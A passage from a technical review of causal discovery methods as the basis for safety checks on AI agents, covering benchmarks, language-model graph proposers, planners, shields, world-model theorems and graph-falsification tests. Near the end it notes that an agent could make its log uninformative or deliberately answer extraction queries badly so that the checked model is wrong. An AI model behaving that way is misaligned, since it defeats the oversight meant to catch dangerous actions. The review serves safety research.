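| TabCausal, another pretrained network | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.47 |
| GIES, a relative of GES | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.47 |
| CDFM, another pretrained network | 0.42 | 0.43 | 0.41 |
| PC | 0.31 | 0.33 | 0.22 |
| NOTEARS | 0.28 | 0.20 | 0.18 |
| Regression in a random order | 0.28 | 0.25 | 0.20 |

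NOTEARS does no better than regressions that add the variables in a random order. PC and GIES have almost the same SHD on the operational systems, 33.5 and 33.4, even though their F1 scores are 0.33 and 0.55. A method can keep its SHD low by drawing few arrows, since a missing arrow adds no more to SHD than a false one. Choosing a method by SHD could therefore favour one that leaves out real arrows, which can make a path check miss real paths.

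On the real tables the order changes. CDFM leads with an F1 of 0.39, TabCausal has 0.34, and FoundCause falls to 0.21. The published graphs for these tables come from experts or experiments and may contain mistakes, and scores vary widely from table to table. But Li and colleagues also give a reason to expect such drops. A pretrained network learns from simulated systems, so a high score on other simulated systems may partly reflect their similarity to its training data. This is a broader version of the variance problem, and rescaling the columns doesn't fix it. Publishing a benchmark can make it worse, because its systems may end up in the next network's training data. Li and colleagues have released half of their benchmark and are keeping the rest for later rounds.

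Adding more data of the same kind brings diminishing returns. On random systems with 30 variables, FoundCause's F1 rises from 0.43 with 100 rows to 0.64 with 1,000, but only to 0.66 with 10,000. Replacing 200 of the 1,000 observational rows with experimental ones improves TabCausal modestly, from 0.42 to 0.45 on operational systems and from 0.47 to 0.53 on scientific formulas.

FoundCause's developers report better results on 14 benchmarks of their own choice. Blöbaum and colleagues compare it with 18 other methods or versions of methods, and it has the best average on all four scores:

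| Score | FoundCause | Best competitor | PC (5% tests) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.883 | 0.856 (CDFM) | 0.724 |
| F1 with directions | 0.531 | 0.516 (GRaSP) | 0.451 |
| F1 without directions | 0.709 | 0.696 (TabCausal-v2) | 0.660 |
| SHD per variable | 0.875 | 0.956 (TabCausal) | 1.394 |

GRaSP, a score-based search that Blöbaum and colleagues ran without any pretraining, comes within 0.015 of FoundCause on directed F1, and each has the best F1 on 3 of the 14 benchmarks. The AUROC comparison is unfair to PC and GRaSP because they output a graph instead of a rating for each arrow.

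These averages are well above the 0.21 from CausalArena's real tables. The two collections share some data, including records from a microservice pet-shop application, but Blöbaum and colleagues' collection also contains data simulated from published networks. They also average ten runs of FoundCause for each data set and prune the result, which they don't do for the other methods.

Even at face value, an SHD of 0.875 per variable means about 35 mistakes in a system of 40 variables. The gap between 0.709 and 0.531 shows that much of the difficulty is in getting directions right. On 102 real pairs of variables, where the only task is to identify which one is the cause, FoundCause is right 76.5% of the time. Hidden confounders are much harder to detect. When Blöbaum and colleagues hid a random 15% of the variables in each benchmark, FoundCause identified the confounded pairs with an F1 of 0.087,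 while FCI scored 0.064 and CDFM 0.052.

### Rare actions in 2,901 firms

Rivers and wind tunnels supply continuous measurements of mechanisms that stay the same, whereas an organisation's logs record rare actions that often happen together and are followed by noisy outcomes. In *Where Causal Discovery Breaks on Real Data*, Jonnalagedda, Baidya and colleagues (2026) test causal discovery on a record of this second kind, covering 2,901 US public firms over 31 quarters from 2018 to 2025. The possible causes are 71 types of corporate action that firms report to the securities regulator, and the possible effects are 11 items from their financial statements, such as revenue or equity.

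Three annotators judged whether an accounting mechanism directly links the action and item in each pair. They worked from written rules and did not see the data. Of the 781 pairs, they marked 222 as direct, 429 as not direct and 130 as uncertain. The uncertain pairs don't count, which leaves 651.

The main score is an AUROC computed within each action, comparing the items the action affects directly with the items it doesn't affect directly. A single AUROC over all pairs would partly rank actions by how common they are, since statistical evidence grows with the number of cases. The score covers only the 43 actions that have items of both kinds.

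The chance score here differs from 0.5 because firms that take an action differ from other firms in many ways, and some items are direct targets far more often than others. To account for this, Jonnalagedda and colleagues shifted each firm's actions by at least five quarters, which destroys the timing but keeps the record of which firms act, and ran every method again. The table shows how far each method exceeds its own score on the shifted data. The last column instead ranks actions for each item, so a method can't score higher by favoring items that are often targets.

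| Method | Within action | Excess over shifted data | Within item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-correlation | 0.824 | 0.237 | 0.643 |
| Longitudinal LiNGAM | 0.700 | 0.057 | 0.506 |
| PCMCI+ | 0.650 | 0.091 | 0.548 |
| Average change after the action | 0.646 | 0.111 | 0.571 |
| Granger model | 0.620 | 0.069 | 0.579 |
| NTS-NOTEARS | 0.575 | 0.052 | 0.380 |
| MiTCD | 0.541 | 0.000 | 0.482 |
| DYNOTEARS | 0.528 | 0.032 | 0.501 |

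The six discovery methods score between 0.528 and 0.700. Cross-correlation, which just correlates each action with later values of each item and averages over firms, scores 0.824. LiNGAM still scores 0.643 on the shifted data, so its 0.700 mostly reflects which firms act.

Cross-correlation's lead doesn't make it a good way to find causes. A rule that ignores the firms' data scores 0.860 by rating each item on how often the annotators called it direct for other actions. Within items, cross-correlation's lead over the Granger model shrinks to 0.064 (0.643 against 0.579), which is within the margin of error. The safer conclusion is that the discovery methods added nothing measurable to a simple correlation.

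One reason is that many actions are too rare for their effects to be detected. Jonnalagedda and colleagues added artificial effects to the real data and looked for them with a simple comparison of firms that act and firms that don't. Detecting an effect of 0.1 standard deviations 80% of the time takes about 752 occurrences of the action. A rough calculation gives a similar figure. The average over m occurrences has a standard error of about 1/√m, and an effect must be about 2.8 standard errors to be detected 80% of the time, so m is about (2.8/0.1)² = 784. Of the 71 actions, 40 occur fewer than 752 times in almost 90,000 firm-quarters of data. An effect half as large is detected only 65% of the time even with 2,000 occurrences.

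These 40 actions account for 132 of the 222 direct pairs. The simple test detects 37% of the direct pairs whose actions are too rare and 69% of the others. A path check that used these detections as its arrows would miss most of the direct effects of rare actions, and would approve those actions if no other route remained. An agent's log could have the same gap, since the most drastic actions are often rare.

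The other reason concerns the independence tests themselves. If the experts' graph is right and there are no hidden confounders, an action with no direct effect on an item should be independent of it once we hold the item's true parents fixed. Jonnalagedda and colleagues took those parents from the experts' graph, so the method didn't have to find them, which is the hardest part of discovery. For items that measure a flow, such as revenue, the AUROC fell from 0.647 to 0.533 instead of rising. This is partly because firms bundle their actions. The median action falls in the same quarter as another action 89% of the time, so adjusting for the other actions removes part of a real effect. Between 64% and 83% of the false associations also survived the adjustment. They may come from hidden confounders, parents missing from the experts' graph, or the limits of the tests.

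The study has several caveats, and they don't all point in the same direction:

- The labels are expert judgements about whether an accounting mechanism is plausible, and no experiment has confirmed them. The annotators agreed unanimously on only 95 of the 222 direct pairs.
- Jonnalagedda and colleagues chose each method's settings with the help of the labels, so the scores in the table are upper bounds.
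- PCMCI+ and SVAR-RFCI, a relative of FCI for time series, were too slow to run in full. Each ran in one fixed configuration that never held more than two variables fixed, although raising this limit in smaller trials didn't improve the scores. SVAR-RFCI drew no arrow for any direct pair in 32 runs, which the study attributes to computational limits and not to confounding.
- A language model extracted the actions from the filings, and an audit of 30 events found two in the wrong category.
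- The record includes only firms that existed throughout, so it leaves out any that went bankrupt or were bought.

The results show that a large log can be uninformative, and that an engineer can find this out before running any discovery method by counting how often each action occurs and how often it occurs alone. They don't prove that the full algorithms would fail on these data.

### Language models as graph proposers

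A language model can propose directed edges from the names of the variables, using information from its training text. This could help where data can't, for example in choosing the direction of an edge within an equivalence class. It also introduces a source of error that doesn't depend on sample size.

The simplest approach is to ask the model about every pair of variables. A system with 76 variables has 2,850 pairs, so a model that is right 99% of the time would make about 28 mistakes. Another approach is to ask only about edges that an algorithm left undirected. This takes fewer questions, but each answer can determine the direction of neighbouring edges through Meek's rules, so one wrong answer can make other edges wrong too.

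Peng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *CauTion*, consult the language model only when algorithms disagree. Their procedure works as follows:

1. Run three discovery algorithms, PC, GES and CaMML, and accept every pair on which all three agree.
2. Ask the language model about 30 of the agreed pairs to estimate how reliable it is, and estimate each algorithm's reliability by how often it agrees with the others.
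3. Settle the disputed pairs by a weighted vote. The weight depends on how far each side's accuracy exceeds 50%, raised to the third power. If the language model is right 90% of the time and the algorithms 80%, the model gets 0.064/(0.064 + 0.027), or about 70% of the vote.
4. Remove any cycles, with the language model's help.

To decide which way each edge points, the program asks each question in both orders and ignores inconsistent answers. On Win95pts, a published network of 76 variables about printer faults, its final graph has an SHD of 28, compared with 69 for the next-best method that uses a language model. The program stays ahead across six language models of different ability.

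On this network the algorithms agree on 96.6% of pairs, and 99.6% of those agreed answers are correct. High accuracy is easy to reach here, because only 112 of the 2,850 pairs share an edge, so a program that always answered "no edge" would be right 96% of the time. The algorithms agree on a wrong answer for about 11 pairs, and the language model has no chance to correct them.

Agreement between algorithms is also weak evidence when they tend to miss the same edges. In the server model with 1,000 rows, PC usually deletes the edge between jobs and delay, and GES would usually omit it too because it barely improves the fit. If CaMML also omitted it, Peng and colleagues' procedure would treat its absence as settled, even though querying a language model could easily have revealed that more jobs may slow a server down. A safety check could instead query the language model about each missing arrow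 whose absence would allow a dangerous action.

Other benchmarks remove the variable names to test whether a language model can reason from independences alone. In Corr2Cause, the model reads which variables are correlated or independent and decides whether a causal claim must follow. GPT-4 scored an F1 of 29.1 out of 100 when the benchmark appeared in 2023. A smaller model reached 92.0 after training on such questions, but fine-tuned models failed when researchers renamed the variables. Those models are old, and a current agent can run PC as a program instead of working through the independences itself.

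Roy and Parbhoo (2026), in *Why LLMs Fail at Causal Discovery and How Interventional Agents Escape*, argue that the failure is fundamental. Under a common simplified theory of training, a model can't give very different scores to two nearly identical inputs. Descriptions of large causal graphs can differ in only a few words, so the model can't reliably tell them apart. In their alternative, the language model answers simple questions, such as whether one variable would change if somebody set another, and a separate program uses the answers to update the probabilities of the candidate graphs. With 100 candidates and answers that are right 90% of the time, their formula gives three rounds of questions.

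Roy and Parbhoo report that their procedure beats trained models by 24% on average on a new benchmark with up to 24 variables. But the correct answer to all 18,000 test questions is "no", so a program that rejected every causal claim would get a perfect score. They also present a chain and a fork as graphs that a better method could tell apart using the stated independences, but no method can, because the two are Markov equivalent. Their procedure escapes this limit only by assuming that the language model can already predict correctly what an intervention would do, which is what a safety check is supposed to determine.

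## Safety results of agents that plan with learned models

Safety checks are meant to prevent harm, which a graph score doesn't measure because it only counts wrong arrows. Measuring harm requires an agent that uses a learned model to choose its actions, in a system where the true consequence of every action is known. Madapathi (2026), in *Outcome-Aware Agents*, built such a test from seven simulated systems, five with 10 variables and two with 20.

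In each episode, a planner receives six candidate actions, each setting one variable to a value. The planner uses its model to predict the next three steps for each action and discards any that it predicts will push the protected variable to its threshold. It then picks the remaining action that most advances a goal defined on another variable. If none remain, it defers, which is the right response in a quarter of the 300 episodes. The protected variable is the one with the most ancestors in the true graph, so the planner has to follow effects along the arrows.

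Noise makes some violations unavoidable, so Madapathi compares each planner with two others. The oracle simulates actions with the true equations, and the "no-model" planner assumes that actions change nothing. If v is the share of episodes in which a planner's action breaks the limit, its excess is

(v − v_oracle) / (v_no-model − v_oracle).

An excess of 0 matches the oracle, and 1 is no better than ignoring the action. In one 10-variable system, the oracle broke the limit in 3.7% of episodes, the no-model planner in 37.7% and a planner with a learned graph in 7.6%, which gives an excess of 0.11. The table shows the averages:

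| Planner's model | Wrong edges, 10 / 20 variables | Excess, 10 variables | Excess, 20 variables |
|---|---|---|---|
| True graph | 0 / 0 | 0.24 | 0.34 |
| Graph learned over the observed variables | 0 / 3.3 | 0.25 | 0.41 |
| Same, but keeping every possible arrow | 76.8 / 319 | 0.30 | 0.44 |
| Graph learned over latent variables | 7.9 / 62.3 | 0.68 | 0.90 |
| Same, but keeping every possible arrow | 76.8 / not run | 0.35 | not run |
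| Best model without a graph | – | 0.31 | 0.53 |

With 10 variables, the learning method recovered the true graph in all 15 runs. The planner still broke the limit in 14.0% of episodes, compared with 8.6% for the oracle. Madapathi attributes the difference to errors in the fitted equations and noise in the starting measurements, neither of which a better graph can fix.

On 20 variables, the learned graphs missed two to four of about 60 arrows and added no false ones. Madapathi blames the missing arrows for the rise in excess from 0.34 to 0.41. That is plausible, but the same model missed just as many arrows when it also trained on examples of what a different action would have done, and its excess was then 0.33. With only two graphs of this size, the difference could be due to chance.

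The learned graph's advantage over models without a graph is also uncertain for single actions on 10 variables. It was safer than the best of those models in only 8 of 15 paired runs. The advantage is clearer for actions that set two variables at once, which never occurred in training. For those actions, the excess was 0.18 with the learned graph and 0.28 without a graph, and the learned graph was safer in 13 of 15 runs.

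### Arrows between the wrong variables

The planners that used latent variables did much worse. Their model first converts the ten readings into ten learned numbers, then learns arrows between those numbers. When an action sets the third reading, the model sets the third learned number, but nothing in the training makes that number correspond to the third reading. The robot that confused distance with brightness had the same problem.

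Madapathi tested this explanation by overwriting the reading itself in the model's prediction, so that the action changed the right variable. This reduced the excess on 10 variables from 0.68 to 0.34.

Counting wrong edges would have ranked these graphs incorrectly for safety. The latent graph with 7.9 wrong edges had almost twice the excess of the one with 76.8. The denser graph contains every possible edge, so it can't omit a causal path, and its equations can give the unnecessary edges little weight.

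One-step prediction error hardly revealed the danger either. On 10 variables, it was 0.033 for the latent model and 0.030 for the model over observed variables. Noise alone contributes 0.02 to this error, however good the model is. In these systems, an action changes only its own variable at the first step, so a one-step test misses its later effects on other variables. The test also restarts from a real observation each time, whereas a planner feeds its own predictions back into the model. Over three steps, measured against the noise-free outcome, the error was 0.032 for the latent model and 0.009 for the model over observed variables.

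An earlier version of the paper reported 36 times fewer violations than a Transformer, a standard neural network. Madapathi withdrew that claim after finding that the model had learned an empty graph in every run. The graph was missing all 8 arrows of the true graph, which gave it a structural Hamming distance of 8 that had looked like a good score. The old safety test didn't expose the mistake because its actions set the protected variable or the goal variable directly, so a planner could pass without knowing any causal links.

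The corrected results come from conditions that favour learning an accurate graph. Half of the training steps include a random intervention, the log contains a noisy reading of every variable, and there are no hidden confounders. Arrows run only from one time step to the next, so time order determines their direction. The experiment therefore shows what a planner can do with a good graph, but not how often an agent's ordinary logs would produce one.

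### Good predictions from a wrong model

Language-model agents can also predict well with a poor graph. *CausaLab* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) puts agents in a simulated laboratory where a hidden causal model determines the properties of crystals. An agent reads earlier measurements, experiments on one crystal and then predicts the resonance frequency of another. At every step, it must also write down its current causal graph and its equation for the frequency.

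With six variables and no experiments, GPT-5.2 predicted the frequency correctly in 92% of cases, but its graphs had an F1 of only 0.47. When it could combine observations with experiments, its accuracy fell to 80% and its F1 rose to 0.80. The prediction task requires only the equation for the frequency, because the agent can read the second crystal's other properties. A safety check would also require knowledge of how those properties affect one another.

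On graphs with four or five variables, the agents left about half of their experiments unused, whether they succeeded or failed. Unlike successful runs, failed runs tended to end with a hypothesis that contradicted data the agent had already collected. Adding one step in which the agent checked its hypothesis against those data raised accuracy on four-variable graphs from 48% to 60%. On the benchmark's 50 graphs, that is 30 correct answers instead of 24, a difference that could be partly luck. The check takes little compute, but it can't reject a wrong graph that fits all the data collected so far.

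A model's internal signs of confidence can be just as misleading. In *When World Models Lie*, Cao and Bansal (2026) tested safety filters on a simulated car that entered a slippery zone, where it moved 1.5 times as fast as its learned model predicted. One filter measured disagreement among several predictors, and another checked whether the model's safety estimates were consistent with each other. The first filter's score stayed below its alarm threshold until the car crashed. The second filter's score stayed at zero for several steps after the car entered the zone, and the car crashed in that test too.

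The error between predicted and observed motion rose as soon as the car entered the zone, and a filter based on this error steered the car away in time. Cao and Bansal acknowledge that their method is reactive and gives no formal safety guarantee. It worked here because the model's mistake caused prediction errors before the crash. It would not catch a mistake about an action the car had not yet tried.

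### Having the right graph and using it

An agent may also fail to use a correct graph. Song and Cai (2027), in *When Do Causal World Models Help Modular LLM Agents*, study agents that coordinate several modules, such as payment and shipping in an online shop. Their system, Causal Compose, infers which modules affect which others, predicts the consequences of a proposed action and asks the agent to revise it if a prerequisite is missing. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed in two customer-service domains and in a text-based household environment:

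| Information given to the agent | Retail | Airline | Household |
|---|---|---|---|
| No world model | 38.1 | 18.2 | 41.8 |
| Model of observed sequences | 33.3 | 33.3 | 37.3 |
| True causal graph | 52.4 | 23.8 | 42.5 |
| Causal Compose | 54.9 | 39.1 | 49.6 |

In the household environment, the agent completed only one more of the 134 tasks with the true graph than with no world model. In the airline domain, it did worse with the true graph than with a model of observed sequences. Presentation can matter a lot. In one test, highlighting the current goal raised success with the true graph from 45% to 75%. These comparisons are small, and most lack confidence intervals. They also measure task success rather than safety, and an agent can complete a task while causing harm elsewhere.

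Song and Cai also prove a result about missing arrows, the most dangerous errors for a path check. Causal Compose keeps an arrow if at least one trial detects a response. Suppose that in each trial the relevant action happens with probability at least q, and the system then detects a real response with probability at least r. To find all E true arrows with probability 1 − δ, it is enough to run

ln(E/δ) / (q · r)

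independent trials per arrow. For 20 arrows, δ = 0.05 and q = r = 0.5, that is 24 trials. But if a controller cancels most of the response, so that r is only 0.01, the number rises to about 1,200.

The theorem doesn't limit false arrows. If each trial has a 5% chance of wrongly detecting a response, the chance of keeping a false arrow after 24 trials is 71%. The system also counts the agent's own actions as interventions, so a hidden confounder can mislead it. Song and Cai's first theorem describes the same problem for models of observed sequences. Checking that the response recurs doesn't solve this, because a stable confounder also produces repeated responses.

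### A learned model with a proof

*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) shows what is needed for a safety proof from a learned model. A shield is a safety check that restricts an agent's choices at every step. The paper's shield uses a transition model, which gives the probability of each next state for every state and action. The transition graph shows which states can follow which, unlike a causal graph, whose arrows connect variables.

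The shield has a budget, which is the probability of a safety violation that it may still allow. Suppose the budget is 5%. An action leads either to a risky state, where the chance of a violation is at least 30%, or to a good state, where it is 1%. If the action led to the risky state in 10 of 100 samples, a shield that used the 10% estimate would calculate a risk of 0.1 × 30% + 0.9 × 1% = 3.9% and allow the action. But a 95% confidence interval for the probability of reaching the risky state extends to 17.6%. At that value the risk is 6.1%, so the robust shield blocks the action.

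Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that if every true transition probability lies within its interval, any policy that obeys the shield keeps the total probability of a violation below the chosen limit. This guarantee therefore holds with the same confidence as the intervals. In simulated tests, the robust shields met the safety requirement, while shields based on point estimates often failed with small or moderate samples. With very little data, the method sometimes couldn't construct a robust shield, which is better than constructing an unsafe one.

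The proof needs samples of every action in every state, at least in a simplified version of the system that keeps what matters for safety. It also needs information that the samples can't provide. If a transition never occurs in 1,000 samples, its probability could still be 0.37%, so the data can't show that it is impossible. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues therefore assume one of two things:

- The user knows the transition graph and only has to estimate the probabilities.
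- The user knows a minimum probability for every transition that can happen. If that minimum is 1%, the chance of missing a given transition in 1,000 samples is only about 0.004%.

The guarantee would fail if a hidden variable affected the outcome, because a state and an action would no longer determine a single set of probabilities. Suppose raising a processor's clock speed causes a shutdown 0.5% of the time in cold air and 20% in warm air, and the state omits the air temperature. If 95% of the samples come from cold periods, the average shutdown rate is about 1.5%, and 10,000 samples give an interval of roughly 1.2% to 1.7%. This interval is accurate for the sampled mix of weather but far too low for an agent that raises the speed on a warm day.

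The experiments avoid this problem by sampling from a simulator, where dangerous actions do no harm. For a real system, the guarantee would then depend on the simulator's accuracy, including the accuracy of any learned causal graph it uses.

### Testing 200 graphs on their own data

Instead of assuming that a model is correct, one can learn it and then test it. Tang, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Causality-aware Safety Testing for Autonomous Driving Systems*, did this with 200 learned graphs, one per simulated traffic scenario. Each graph has 39 yes-or-no variables, which record where other vehicles are, what the tested car does and whether a collision occurs. Tang and colleagues conclude from several tests that the graphs are correct, but the tests give much weaker support than that:

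- Tests of the graph's structure had an average p-value of 0.001, which they count as success. In an ordinary conditional independence test, a low p-value is evidence against the independence that the graph implies, so it would count against the graph. If the p-value instead compares the graph with randomly relabelled ones, it shows only that the graph beats those.
- Estimated effects barely changed when they added a random common cause or removed part of the data. An invented variable unrelated to the data can't stand in for a real confounder. In the petrol market, adding a column of random numbers would leave the wrong estimate of +1 almost unchanged.
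- The learning method, LiNGAM, assumes linear equations with continuous noise, which yes-or-no variables don't satisfy.

The graphs can still be useful, because they only help choose which scenarios to test next. Tang and colleagues' program more often changes the vehicles with the largest estimated effect on the tested car. It found an average of 98.4 violations per scenario type, compared with 42.4 for the best competing method. When they replaced these targeted changes with random ones, the average fell to 52.6.

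The simulator detects collisions, so a wrong graph can waste testing time but can't cause a crash to be recorded as a pass. The results therefore support using the graphs to search for failures, but not to approve driving decisions. A simpler search rule, such as changing the nearest vehicles first, might work as well.

### What competent agents must know

The agent may already have the accurate causal model that the safety check lacks. *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves that an agent must have learned such a model if it makes good decisions under a wide enough range of changes to its environment.

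The proof works by inferring probabilities from an agent's decisions. Suppose an agent bets on whether an alarm will sound. An experimenter forces the alarm off in some share of cases and tells the agent what that share is. If the agent switches its bet from "yes" to "no" when the share passes 37.5%, the alarm must sound 80% of the time when nobody interferes, because 0.625 × 0.8 = 0.5. Repeating this with the chip temperature fixed at different values shows whether temperature influences the alarm.

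Richens and Everitt show that such switching points almost always determine an optimal agent's whole causal graph among the variables that affect its utility, along with their probabilities. For a slightly suboptimal agent, they determine an approximate model, which may omit weak causal links. The exceptions to "almost always" are of the same kind as those in the usual defence of faithfulness. For instance, if a variable changes only the spread of an outcome and not its average, the best decision may stay the same.

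The theorem requires the agent to make good decisions under interventions on every variable in the environment. It also assumes that the agent's decision doesn't change any part of the environment that affects the utility, as with a bet or a diagnosis. This assumption excludes most actions that a safety check would review, although Richens and Everitt expect the result to extend to them.

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, cover agents that do change their environment. They assume that the agent observes the full state, that there are finitely many states, each reachable from every other, and that the transition probabilities never change. Suppose that the agent can pursue any goal made of up to n successive steps, and that its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible. Its choices between goals then determine every transition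 probability P with an error of at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

For n = 100 and δ = 0.1, the maximum error is about 7.5 percentage points when P is 50% and 1.5 points when P is 1%. In the second case, the error is larger than the probability, so an agent this competent could still treat a 1% risk of disaster as zero. Richens and colleagues note that imperfect agents need not learn rare transitions. They also prove that an agent that considers only the immediate result of its next action need not learn any transition probabilities.

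### Why the safety check can't simply borrow the agent's model

These theorems describe what someone could recover by asking an agent to decide under many different interventions or goals. A safety check usually has only a log of what the agent did under ordinary conditions. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) shows how little an observer can infer from such a log, even about an agent that correctly predicts every effect of its decisions in its training environment.

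In their example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments, and blood pressure also affects the outcome. Two different causal models give identical results for both treatments: 40% of patients do well with the first and 60% with the second. Now suppose that patients also take a drug that fixes their blood pressure at a certain level. Working through the equations gives these success rates:

| Causal model | First treatment | Second treatment |
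|---|---|---|
| Model A | 20% | 80% |
| Model B | 80% | 40% |

An observer can't tell which model the AI has learned, so they can't predict which treatment it will choose. They also can't use a causal graph learned from the same records to determine which treatment is better.

Bellot and colleagues also derive the exact condition for ruling out a decision in the new situation. It depends largely on how often that situation already occurred in training. In the example, only 40% of patients naturally had the blood pressure that the drug produces, which is too few. If 90% had it, and among them 90% did well with the second treatment and 40% with the first, the observer could rule out the first treatment. Bellot and colleagues also prove that an observer can't tell from behaviour alone whether an AI regards its own decisions as harmful or fair.

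A competent agent can make its log less informative by acting on information the log omits or by keeping a variable steady, as Kennaway's controller does. A graph learned from that log may be wrong about the effects of the agent's actions even when the agent understands them perfectly.

Richens and colleagues provide algorithms for extracting the model directly from the agent, without the log, in small, fully observed environments. The error bound holds only if the agent answers every query competently. If the agent deliberately chose badly on some queries, the extracted model could be wrong about exactly the actions that need to be checked for safety.

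## Tests and experiments that can expose a wrong graph

Engineers who have only a log and a learned graph can still look for contradictions between the two. The easiest way is to reuse the independence tests the algorithm already ran.

### Comparing a graph with its own tests

The graph that PC returns implies a result for each independence test the algorithm ran. Faltenbacher and colleagues define the coherency score as the share of tests whose actual result matches the implied one. A score below 1 means at least one test gave a wrong result or an assumption failed. The calculation needs no new tests and takes at most about half a second for nine variables.

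The score detects some cancellations. In one of the paper's examples, X influences Y directly with a coefficient of 2 and also through a chain X → Z → W → Y, whose coefficients multiply to −2. PC finds X and Y independent, deletes the edge between them and returns X – Z – W – Y. That chain implies that X and Y are dependent, which contradicts the test that deleted the edge. The average score was about 0.88 with both 1,000 and 10,000 rows. Errors due to small samples tend to disappear as the data grow, so a score that stays low suggests a failed assumption.

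The server model has the same kind of cancellation with one fewer variable on the indirect route, and its wrong graph, A → M ← H, scores a perfect 1. The score can also miss hidden confounders. On the two-column data-centre log, PC runs one test, finds a dependence and keeps the edge, so it scores 1. PC also scores 1 on three variables if each pair has its own hidden common cause, because it connects every pair, and a graph with every possible edge implies no independence that a test could contradict. With four variables in a ring, where only neighbours share a hidden cause, PC scores at most 15/16 even if every test is correct, while FCI scores 1, so the comparison correctly favours FCI.

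Faltenbacher and colleagues also ran PC on 10,400 random graphs and found that the average score fell as the structural Hamming distance to the true graph rose. They plot averages over 100 graphs at a time, which doesn't show how well the score predicts the error in any one graph. All coefficients were between 0.8 and 1.2, so the simulations left out weak arrows and direct effects that oppose indirect ones, both of which can leave a wrong graph with a score of 1.

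### Comparing a graph with shuffled copies

A graph usually implies many independences that PC never tested, and a graph drawn by an expert comes with no tests at all. One can test every implied independence, but it's hard to know how many failures to expect. *Toward Falsifying Causal Graphs Using a Permutation-Based Test* (Eulig, Mastakouri and colleagues, 2023) found that even widely accepted graphs often fail these tests. With tests at the 5% level, 8% of the implied independences failed for a protein-signalling network, 22% for the services of a web application and 50% for a table of car data.

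One test compares a causal graph with random copies that keep its shape but shuffle the variable names. It counts how often the graph and each copy fail to match the data. The p-value is the share of copies that have no more failures than the original. Unusually, a high p-value counts against the graph, because it means that random labels fit the data about as well.

The program also computes how many shuffled copies are Markov equivalent to the original. If there are many, the test can't reject or support the graph. For example, three variables can be placed on A → M ← H in six ways. Two of these keep M in the middle and give the same graph, so the p-value can't fall below 1/3 and the test is useless for the server model.

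Larger graphs can pass the test despite many mistakes. On simulated data, it rejected wrong graphs in every setting only once they had at least 1.5 mistakes per true arrow, or 30 mistakes for a graph with 20 true arrows. On the three real data sets, half a mistake per arrow was enough for rejection. A graph that lacks only the one arrow that makes an action dangerous would still be far better than random, so it could pass. Equivalent graphs always pass or fail together, so the test can't distinguish between the three explanations of congestion in the online shop.

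Eulig and colleagues advise caution when testing learned graphs. PC builds its graph from some of the independences being tested, so only those it neither used nor indirectly relied on provide new evidence. Even so, some learned graphs fail the test. On the protein data, the graphs from NOTEARS and from CAM, a method for nonlinear equations, were not significantly better than random.

### Running the algorithm on fewer columns

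In *Self-Compatibility*, Faller, Vankadara and colleagues (2023) run the same algorithm on different subsets of the variables and check whether the resulting graphs can all be true. Their opening example has the structure the server model would have if the log also recorded network congestion N, which lengthens the delay H and is unrelated to the jobs A and the capacity M.

- On A, M and H, PC usually returns A → M ← H, as before.
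- On M, H and N, it finds that M and N are independent and returns M → H ← N.

The arrow between M and H can't point both ways, so at least one of the graphs is wrong. When PC is run on all four columns, the same contradiction appears as a conflict over the direction of one edge. Faltenbacher and colleagues prove that overwriting one of the two directions always leaves a test result that contradicts the graph, so the coherency score would still reveal the conflict.

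The wrong server graph passes without the congestion column, because it is consistent with every graph that PC learns from a pair of its variables. An algorithm can also pass with graphs that contain no information about the system. Faller and colleagues describe one that sorts the variables by a simple rule, draws every arrow that the order allows and adds a hidden confounder to every pair, so its graphs never contradict each other.

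Faller and colleagues used a method that allows hidden confounders to measure the share of causal effects on which the graphs disagreed in 100 simulated data sets. The partial correlation between this share and the structural Hamming distance was 0.52, after adjusting for the density of the true graphs. When they used this share to choose between two settings of the algorithm, they chose the better one 68% of the time and the worse one 28%. They give no threshold for acceptable disagreement.

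### How often an edge reappears

Another common approach is bootstrapping, which draws as many rows as the log contains, at random and with replacement, and runs the algorithm again on that sample. After perhaps 100 repetitions, the share of graphs that contain an edge serves as a measure of confidence in it. *Towards Automated Causal Discovery* (2024) warns that this share estimates how often the method would output the edge, not the probability that the edge is real.

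In the server model with 1,000 rows, the edge between jobs and delay is missing from about 80% of the resampled graphs on average. If jobs and delay were unrelated, it would be missing from about 83%, so the frequencies barely distinguish the two cases. A hidden confounder is no easier to detect, because the edge between clock speed and safety margin appears in nearly every resample and the regressions all give an effect near +0.5.

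On bootstrapped data, a 5% test leaves out an edge between unrelated variables 83% of the time, rather than the 95% one might expect, because duplicated rows make chance patterns look stronger. *An extensive simulation study evaluating the interaction of resampling techniques* (Banerjee, Andrews and Kummerfeld, 2025) shows that a bootstrapped table's effective sample size is only about half its number of rows, and that using this smaller number in the tests corrects their false-rejection rate. *Simulations evaluating resampling methods for causal discovery* (2019) describes an older finding that a common scoring rule chooses overly dense graphs on bootstrapped data.

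Resampling is more useful against ordinary sampling error. In simulations by Banerjee and colleagues, it removed many false edges and gave adequately calibrated frequencies, although no version was best in every case. They scored only whether two variables shared an edge, not its direction. *Obtaining Accurate Probabilistic Causal Inference by Post-Processing Calibration* (2017) notes that bootstrap frequencies need not be calibrated even with unlimited resamples. It suggests correcting them with a small, unbiased sample of variable pairs whose true causal relationship is known. For an agent's environment, getting that sample would usually require experiments.

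Very low edge probabilities need particular care. *Scalable Bayesian structure learning of directed acyclic graphs via Laplace approximation* (2026) computes edge probabilities with a Bayesian method and tests them on 12 simulated graphs. About 2% of the 7,046 candidate edges in the lowest-probability group were real, although the group's average predicted probability rounded to zero. The paper still concludes that values near 0 or 1 are trustworthy, but 2% is roughly 12 missed edges per graph, and any of them could cause a path check to give a false pass.

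Confidence in each edge of a route also doesn't guarantee the same confidence in the whole route. *Bootstrap aggregation and confidence measures to improve time series causal discovery* (2023) points out that counting edges separately loses information about which ones occur together. If two edges each appear in 90% of the resampled graphs, the route through both could appear in 80% to 90% of them. A path check should therefore count the graphs that contain a complete route.

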